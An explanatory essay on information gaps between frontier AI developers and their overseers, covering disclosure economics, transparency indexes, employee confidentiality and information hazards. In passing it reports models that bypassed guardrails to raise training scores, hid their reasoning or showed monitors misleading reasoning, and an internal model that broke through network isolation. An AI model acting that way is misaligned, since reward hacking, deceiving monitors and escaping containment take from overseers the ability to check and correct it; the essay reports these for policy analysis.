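# Information Asymmetry in AI Development: Which Secrets Are Legitimate and Which Defeat Oversight

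## What developers know and outsiders do not

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant things that another does not. In AI development, the better-informed party is usually a frontier developer, a company such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The other party is an overseer, any outsider meant to check the developer, whether a regulator, a legislature, a court, an evaluator or the public. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims.

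Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, which outsiders know as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimate is rough because it comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, but these employees could run the model and see which parts of their own jobs it took over.

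A regulator in California could do neither. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, a large developer sends officials a confidential quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the law requires only summaries, not the evaluation data behind them, and gives officials no independent way to verify them. The public has the productivity figure because Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, which spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff.

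### What developers hold

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, treats information asymmetries as one of four obstacles to managing the risks of AI. According to the report, developers do not disclose much of what they know about their training data, the results of their internal tests and the safety problems they ran into while building a model. A full inventory must also include computing power, unreleased models, how companies use their own models, incidents, and the reasoning behind release decisions.

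Companies usually limit what they publish about how they acquired and processed their training data. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting intellectual property and the security of the model, but add that withholding this information can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. The data also matter for safety. Researchers have shown that filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so an auditor who cannot find out what a model was trained on has one less way to judge what it may be able to do. Training methods are also mostly hidden from the public, though selected evaluators see some of the evidence about them. Governments have mostly lacked the power to demand that evidence. In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025,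 would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it was still a proposal in January 2026.

How a company uses its computing power, or compute, reveals a good deal about where it is heading. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that a shift of compute and staff towards internal use signals how fast a company is automating its own research. Developers will also regard these figures as strategically sensitive, because a rival could infer from them that a large new training run had begun. METR saw enough at Anthropic to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's recent acceleration. Readers of METR's published work have to take that conclusion on trust, and they cannot check it by repeating the experiment, as they might in another science.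 Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Internal test results reach more people, though unevenly. Developers commonly publish selected benchmark scores when they release a model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes the voluntary tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs on models before deployment, and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave that centre and Britain's AI Security Institute non-public versions of their safety classifiers to attack. European regulators get detailed evaluation results when a developer places a model on the market, but for a model that stays inside the company they get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

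The problems that staff encounter while training a model are much harder to see from outside. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources who described models that bypassed safety guardrails when that raised their training scores, and others that hid their reasoning or showed human monitors a misleading version of it. An outsider can conclude that such behavior occurs at both companies, but can't tell how often, in which models, or how bad the worst case was.

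Developers also know about models they have not released. Delaney and Acharya note that every major commercial model spends months inside its company before release, and some may never be released. Kwon and Casper explain that outsiders can learn about a released model without the company's help, because users complain about it and researchers, competitors and journalists examine it. A model used only internally leaves no such evidence, so a regulator cannot independently establish that it exists. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to register, but the register does not list their internal systems. Selected evaluators can learn more. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Data on internal models can change conclusions about the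 rate of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi observes that someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could reasonably claim that the rate had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, a claim that fails once the internal models are included.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, including one it has not released. Kwon and Casper confine the term to systems available only within the company, while Charnock and colleagues also count models that customers can use, provided that staff use them for work such as AI research or generating training data. The wider sense is more useful here, because a model on public sale may also be writing the code that trains its successor. An overseer would want to know, for instance, how long the model works without a human steering it, or what proportion of changes to the training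 pipeline a human expert reviews. State regulators receive at most a summary that bears on these matters. The public gets occasional remarks, such as Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" late in its development. An evaluator may get considerably more. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, included some results of the company's internal monitoring and the list of questions in its staff survey on model use.

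When a model attacks someone else's systems, the victim knows and can speak about it, but outsiders depend on the company to disclose incidents that stay inside it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. Outsiders know this because OpenAI disclosed it, most recently in the statement of 18 November covered in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, provide for reports to regulators on serious incidents, but they do not let regulators see ordinary operations, against which a near miss would stand out.

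Finally, developers know the reasoning behind a decision to release a model or hold it back. The public can often read the criteria, since 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it rarely sees how managers applied them. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Access to the underlying evidence can change that judgement, at least partly. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's August report. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

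A company's board can in principle ask for everything in this inventory, but little has been published about how much the directors of AI companies receive. Charnock and colleagues name board members and safety staff among the people whom fuller disclosure would reassure, which suggests that some of the information gap exists within companies.

### Kinds of gap

Economists distinguish hidden information, which one party knows and the other does not, from hidden action, which one party takes where the other cannot see it. The pace of progress inside Anthropic in the summer of 2026 was hidden information. The company published a risk report in August, and METR, which had seen the private version and other internal data, judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research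 group says*). An example of hidden action could arise if a developer promised human review of every change a model makes to its training code. Outsiders could read the promise, but they could not learn from any published document whether tired engineers were approving the changes unread.

A single honest disclosure can fix hidden information, at least for a while, but hidden action requires someone to keep watching, or records that someone can inspect afterwards. Internal deployment tends to produce both problems at once. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day through February while connecting it to new tools. By March its capabilities may have changed substantially, so that the January assessment, though accurate when it was made, no longer describes the system in use. Yet no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure under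 the company's own criteria.

The reason an outsider lacks a piece of information also matters. Secrecy means that the developer has the information and deliberately withholds it. A secret is shallow if outsiders know it exists and deep if they do not suspect it. Developers have commercial and legal incentives to stay silent, but secrecy alone does not imply any particular motive.

Privacy is people's claim to control information about themselves. A developer's logs hold users' conversations, and an employee who reports in a survey how much of her job a model now does may reasonably want to stay anonymous. A company can respect her privacy and still publish the survey's totals.

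Confidentiality means sharing information under a duty not to pass it on. California's quarterly summaries are shared this way, as is much of what evaluators receive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing such terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Confidential sharing informs only the overseer who receives the information, so a reader told that a company "shared" its evidence also needs to know who received it.

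Some things are unknown to developers too, so nobody is withholding them. Bengio and colleagues separate gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries for this reason. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge from training, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable for the company as well. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it in full would have let more people debate what it meant, but would not have settled the question. Ignorance is harder to separate from secrecy when a company could run a revealing test and decides not to.

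### What it takes to guide a technology

People guide a technology when they can affect how its makers develop and use it, whether through law and public institutions or through the pressure of an informed public. This takes at least four abilities. They need to notice when something calls for attention, such as a new model that is speeding up a company's research. They need to question the developer and tell a good answer from an evasive one. They need to decide whether to impose conditions, stop the activity or leave it alone. And they need to enforce that decision, which requires a way to find out whether the developer complied.

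Different oversight tasks require different information. Someone can notice that a powerful model is in internal use without knowing how the company trained it. An inspector enforcing a rule about human review needs the review records but has little use for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had a similar division of labour in mind when they urged California's lawmakers to adopt a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wrote that outsiders knew too little about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment and effects after deployment.

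Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in regulating internal models. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, then assesses compliance and enforces the rules. A failure at an early step tends to prevent the later ones. Jurisdiction often depends on facts such as a model's training compute or its uses, but the regulator cannot compel developers to disclose those facts until it has established jurisdiction. Even strong powers to demand documents do not solve this problem if the official does not know which company to ask or what to ask for.

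More disclosure also has drawbacks, some of which affect the people it is meant to protect. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would damage the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. An overseer who shares his worry about speed might accept that argument and still want to know who outside Anthropic can test it. The question for this case and every item in the inventory is whether the information gap leaves people able to notice, question, decide and enforce.

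## Why developers do not volunteer all they know

Economists have a well-known argument that sellers have a commercial reason to publish what they know, because customers who cannot judge a product will assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet. If that held for frontier AI, Anthropic would lose customers over its redactions, and legislators could leave disclosure to the market.

### From lemons to full disclosure

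The theory began with Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which considered a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. In an example from Autor (2004), *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, buyers would pay $2,000 for a good car and $1,000 for a bad one (a "lemon"), while owners of good cars will not sell for less than $1,600. If half the cars are lemons, buyers will pay at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars therefore keep them, only lemons stay on the market, and the price falls to $1,000 or less. Akerlof added that sellers in such a market have little reason to offer good quality, because it raises the average for all sellers, who share most of the reward. A developer is in a similar position if outsiders cannot see its careful safety work.

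Akerlof's sellers cannot prove that their cars are good. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when sellers can prove quality. Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each developer knows its own score. It can publish the score for free, in a form that outsiders can verify, or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers pay in proportion to the safety they expect.

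If every developer stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average score, 0.5. A developer that scored 0.8 would be underrated, so it publishes its score, as does every other developer above 0.5. Customers now know the silent developers score between 0 and 0.5, and expect 0.25 from them. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 then do better by publishing, which lowers the expectation for the rest to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only a developer at exactly 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

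Economists call this process unravelling. Autor describes the result as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's. Which of the two applies depends on whether sellers can disclose credibly and how much it costs them.

Proposals to govern AI through markets rely on similar reasoning. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, want insurers, auditors, corporate buyers and investors to put a price on AI risk, using standardised disclosures to compare companies. They cite commercial property, for example, where insurers raised premiums on buildings exposed to natural disasters, and some owners installed new roofs and negotiated better rates. But an insurer can inspect a roof, and Tomei and colleagues concede that weaknesses in many AI systems are hard to assess because the systems are opaque. They do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

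### Where unravelling stops

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs 0.1 on the same scale and every developer below some cut-off stays silent, customers value the silent developers at half the cut-off. A developer at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so its score minus 0.1 equals half its score. The cut-off is therefore 0.2, and the least safe fifth of developers stay silent. For a frontier developer, an auditor's fee is probably the smaller part of the cost. Publication may also give a rival a useful technique or a plaintiff useful evidence, and the cost of helping a plaintiff is likely to be highest for the worst results.

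Disclosure can fail even when it is free, if outsiders do not know whether a developer has anything to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed this in 1985 for managers who may or may not hold information that investors want. Suppose outsiders think there is a 75% chance that an AI developer has tested its model. A developer that has not tested cannot prove it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent developer is withholding results or has none.

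Take 100 such developers, and let *t* be the score below which those that have tested hide their results. The 25 that have not tested are silent, and their models average 0.5. Of the 75 that have tested, 75*t* are silent, and theirs average *t*/2. A developer that scored exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and passing for an average silent developer:

*t* = (25 × 0.5 + 75*t* × *t*/2) / (25 + 75*t*)

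This simplifies to 3*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is *t* = 1/3. At that cut-off, 25 developers are hiding bad results that average 1/6. Customers can't tell them apart from the 25 untested developers, which average 1/2, so they value all 50 at 1/3. A developer that scored 0.2 is better off silent, while the untested developers lose because customers undervalue them.

Even slight doubt about whether a developer has tested lets it keep some results hidden. If outsiders were 99% sure that it had tested, the cut-off would fall only to 1/11, and the worst 9% of results would stay hidden. Outsiders could remove the doubt by learning which tests a developer had run, even without the results, because they could then tell when it was withholding a result.

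A situation close to Dye's arose in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

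Outsiders must also be able to verify what a developer publishes. Otherwise a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one, and outsiders cannot tell them apart, just as buyers in Akerlof's used-car market cannot tell good cars from bad. Akerlof warned that in such a market "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out".

For frontier AI, the most serious failure concerns harms to people who are not customers. A bank that buys a coding model wants to know whether it will leak the bank's data. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence that a stranger could not use the same model to design a pathogen, and the people the pathogen would kill may not be customers who could take their business elsewhere. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), the expected return minus a penalty for how much that return varies, where λ is the investor's aversion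 to risk. They note that the expected return is private, so it leaves out harms to others unless someone adds them.

They also report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. Such a promise can be informative because it costs least for a seller who knows the product is good, which is why Grossman's 1981 paper dealt with warranties. But the promise is made to the customer, so third parties learn little from it about their own risk.

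### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If the market does not lead developers to publish bad results, a legislature could require them to. But developers have to acquire information before they can disclose it. In 1994, the legal economist Steven Shavell examined how a duty to disclose affects a seller's decision to acquire information.

Dye's example shows how requiring disclosure can discourage testing. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests has a one-in-three chance of a score it will hide, in which case customers value its model at 1/3. Otherwise it publishes a score that averages 2/3. Its expected value is therefore (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, compared with 1/3 if it does not test, so testing is worth 2/9. Now suppose the law requires every developer to publish any result it has. Customers then know that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested,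 and they value its model at the average, 1/2. A developer that tests can also expect 1/2, because good and bad results balance out. If testing costs anything, a developer that cares only about price will therefore not do it.

The usual remedy is to require the testing too. This closes the gap in principle, but a regulator must then specify the tests, and a developer that would rather not find a problem can run the mildest tests that comply.

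Shavell did not conclude that sellers should be free to keep quiet. Voluntary disclosure encourages some wasteful testing, since a seller may test only to get a better price, without anyone using the result to make or choose a safer product. When customers can use the result, they will pay more for a tested product, so a seller who must disclose still has a reason to test. That reason is weaker for frontier AI, because much of the benefit of testing for dangerous capabilities goes to people who pay the developer nothing.

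Liability is another way to restore the incentive. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found in 2012 that if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, even when it is not at fault, voluntary and mandatory disclosure lead to the same outcome, because the company bears the cost of its own ignorance. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than any developer could pay for.

Developers run many tests anyway, because they need to know whether a model works. The disincentive to test matters most for tests that are easy to skip and likely to produce unwelcome results, such as a search for signs that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

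### Other ways to manage information

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, describes four practices, based on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. The first is information generation, in which a company influences what information exists, for example by avoiding a test or shaping how research is done. A company can also control who sees the information, affect how far people trust it, or avoid acknowledging the risk.

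The tobacco and chemical industries offer well-documented cases of companies not volunteering what they knew. American cigarette companies set up a research committee in 1954 and used it to fund work on causes of disease other than smoking. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million to settle allegations by the US Environmental Protection Agency that it had withheld information about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon.

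Drug trials are perhaps the most useful comparison, because researchers have been able to count the results that went unpublished. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration against the journal literature. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. Turner and his colleagues could show otherwise because the regulator had a record of every registered trial. No regulator has a comparable record of the tests that AI developers run on their models.

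Ezell and Bucknall say only that AI companies may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort evidence of risk. The industrial cases show that companies elsewhere have acted on such incentives, but not that any given AI developer has. Several of Ezell and Bucknall's seven kinds of remedy bear on the problem Shavell raised. Mandatory experiments would produce the missing results, and assessments by outsiders would stop the developer from choosing the tests. Ezell and Bucknall also suggest expanding legal privileges, which could let a company write down its worries with less fear that a plaintiff will use them in court.

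### What companies publish

The most detailed record of what AI companies make public is an annual index that researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers compiled reports from public sources using an AI agent, and checked its findings by hand. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or clarify their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

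The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle, with Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have no incentive to earn a very good one. A middling score would also be embarrassing if customers judged silence as harshly as the unravelling argument requires.

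Companies are much more willing to publish what their models can do than what risks they pose. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed capability evaluations, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives: a capability score helps sell the product, while a risk result could increase liability and invite lawsuits. Even the capability results are hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat their capability tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

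Some of the results do support the market argument. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, averaged more than twice the score of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are not frontier developers. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so it probably has fewer valuable secrets to protect. Developers were most opaque about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

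The trend is harder to interpret because the researchers made the 2025 test stricter. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Fifty-five of the 2025 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so the 17-point fall does not measure how much more secretive companies became. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives the same warning.

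There are other signs of a real decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that refused said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, despite having one of the highest scores. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

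WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a separate review of safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave no company more than a C+ in July 2026. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments.

Companies sometimes publish more when asked. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about that protection, according to an earlier study cited by Wan and colleagues. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, some in disclosures that the index had prompted. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The companies were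 asked for a general description that carried little security risk, so their answers are weak evidence that they would also disclose a damaging test result if asked.

### What employees may say

Employees know things that their company does not publish, but their contracts may forbid them to talk. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, often a large part of what they had earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. This made it a deep secret, because outsiders who heard no complaints from former employees did not know that a contract might be the reason. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised after the report. The company said it would not take back vested equity, and it released former employees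 from the promise except where the obligation was mutual.

Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024, some of them anonymously. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their claim that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not think the companies could all be relied on to share it voluntarily. Broad confidentiality agreements, they wrote, prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, because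 they cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation. They did not ask for a general right to publish company secrets, and they accepted that employees should use such a channel first if one existed. If there was none, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

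OpenAI's former employees can now criticise the company, and since January 2026 California law has protected certain employees who report catastrophic risks. But permission to criticise an employer does not end a duty of confidentiality, so a former employee may be free to call a company reckless but not to reveal the test result that led her to think so. The sources who described unsafe models to Mills stayed anonymous.

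OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to the channels it already had, including an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee that includes board members. Reports made through these channels go to the company itself, which was the signatories' complaint. OpenAI also argued that confidentiality protects more than its business, because unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI.

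## Secrecy that prevents harm

When OpenAI told its employees that leaks could help malicious actors, it was using an argument that governments have long used to classify weapon designs. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some true information enables people to do serious harm.
2. Withholding it lowers the chance of that harm.
3. Lowering that chance is worth more than the scrutiny and defensive work that people could have done with the information.
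4. Withholding the information is therefore justified.

The premises must all be true of the same information, so a developer that can establish them for a model's weights has not thereby established them for its incident records.

### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types it describes matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or merely from the knowledge that something is possible, because a capable person can work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from information that is already published, because an attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm,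 and public discussion of the most potent ones shortens the search.

Bostrom also classifies information hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who threatens us, while a competitiveness hazard strengthens a rival who may mean no harm. Commercial damage alone is not a public danger, but developers often have both hazards in mind when they withhold information. Anthropic, for example, gave reasons of both kinds for its redactions to METR's assessment.

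His list also includes information asymmetry, because of the market failures Akerlof described. He suggests that the best response to some hazards of this type may be to provide more information. A developer that hides a bad test result may therefore prevent one information hazard and create another.

For an AI developer, the clearest data hazard is the weights of a model that could help with a serious attack. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy, and a thief has to pay only for the computers to run the model, not for its original training.

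An unpatched vulnerability is a software flaw that the vendor has not yet fixed. Its details help attackers until users install a fix. A flaw in the developer's own network could expose the model's weights.

Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Detailed transcripts of these tests could guide an attacker by showing which tasks the model does well and where it makes mistakes. The overall conclusion, for example that the model has crossed the developer's danger threshold, gives much less guidance, although it does suggest which model to try. A developer can therefore have a good reason to withhold the transcripts but a much weaker one to withhold the conclusion.

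### Whether withholding prevents the harm

Most people accept that some true information is dangerous, but it is harder to show that withholding a particular piece of it will help. The genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu virus were already public when Bostrom wrote, so a company that refused to repeat them would have protected almost nobody.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases in which an attacker would get the knowledge even if it weren't published, perhaps by discovering it or learning it from another attacker. Publication makes little difference in these cases, or when an attacker can't use the knowledge. It therefore makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

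As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a technique. Fifty could discover it themselves, and 800 could not use it even with the research paper, so publishing the paper adds 150 capable attackers. If the researchers also publish working code, and 500 of the 800 can run it, the total added rises to 650. Withholding the code would avoid most of the increase. Releasing model weights adds attackers who cannot afford to train a model, while a new scientific insight matters more to highly skilled attackers, who could write the code themselves.

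Researchers sometimes argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right as a rule for a profession, because otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But one company cannot make its competitors keep quiet. If they are going to publish in six months, its own secrecy delays the result by only six months, and defenders can use that time only if somebody tells them what to prepare for.

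Clumsy suppression can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Similarly, an attacker who learns that a company is hiding an idea may conclude the idea is worth pursuing.

### Attackers, defenders and the case for openness

Publication can prevent harm too, by warning potential victims and giving researchers what they need to build defences. Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the offence-defence balance of knowledge.

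Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A vendor can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. Publishing how to make a new biological virus is more dangerous, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe's most lopsided example is nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when a published centrifuge design would have helped a country make a bomb but would not have helped its neighbour build a better bunker.

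Sometimes a defence exists but is too expensive to deploy widely. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to replace the whole lock system, and each building would have needed its own replacement. Blaze came from computer security, where researchers routinely publish flaws, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

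AI researchers had a similar dispute in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but at first withheld the larger versions because people could use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics argued, as others had in computer security, that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed models to study. Two master's students at Brown University tried to demonstrate the first point by replicating GPT-2 and publishing the result. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to understand the threat and help develop tools against it.

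The general case for openness, which does not depend on those models, is that outsiders who inspect a system will notice faults its makers missed, and that the makers will face pressure to fix faults everyone knows about. A company that controls the information can decide that a fault is not worth fixing, or not admit that it exists. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Shevlane and Dafoe cite, argued that publishing source code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of them improve the code. By contrast, he argued, an army that published a map of its landmines would learn little from outsiders.

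Shevlane and Dafoe reply that society is much harder to patch than software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice by phone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection is only a partial answer. A system that detected synthetic voices might have to monitor ordinary calls, and it would sometimes raise false alarms. The Grover team also found that when they filtered the model's articles through their own detector, those that passed were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

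They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. GPT-2 turned out not to be a clear example. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That suggests the original worry was premature, but it is weak evidence about later, far more capable models.

Their framework also leaves out every benefit of publication except security. For example, openness lets outsiders see what a laboratory is working on, which Shevlane and Dafoe say is necessary for holding it accountable. A developer could therefore prove that publication would help attackers more than defenders without showing that secrecy was worth the loss of scrutiny. But the case for openness does not always require publishing to everyone. Inspection finds faults when many competent people with different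 interests take part, so a few hundred vetted researchers might find most of the faults that the whole world would.

### Limits on scope and time

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. He wanted designers to confine secrecy to something small that they could easily change. Modern cryptographers publish their algorithms, let other people attack them for years, and keep only the key secret.

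AI developers can follow his principle only in part. A model's weights are a very large secret and very expensive to replace. But the methods that protect them should still work after being described in general terms, as most companies in the transparency index have already done. Safeguards based on machine learning are riskier to publish, because attackers who have a copy can practise against it, as Grover's detector showed. A developer may have good reason to withhold the software that screens dangerous requests, but it has less reason to hide what kinds of request the software should block or how often it failed in tests.

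Coordinated vulnerability disclosure puts a time limit on secrecy. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and withholds the details until a set date. Under rules that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted in 2021, vendors have 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, users get another 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details. In 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each report, that the report exists. A case under these rules might go as follows:

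- **1 March:** A researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor.
- **8 March:** The researcher announces which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details.
- **10 April:** The vendor releases a patch.
- **10 May:** The researcher publishes the details.
- **30 May:** If the vendor had still not released a patch, the researcher would publish the details anyway.

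From 8 March the flaw is a shallow secret, and outsiders also know when they will learn more. The deadline stops the vendor from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero shortens the deadline from 90 days to seven, because users who do not know to protect themselves are most at risk from continued secrecy.

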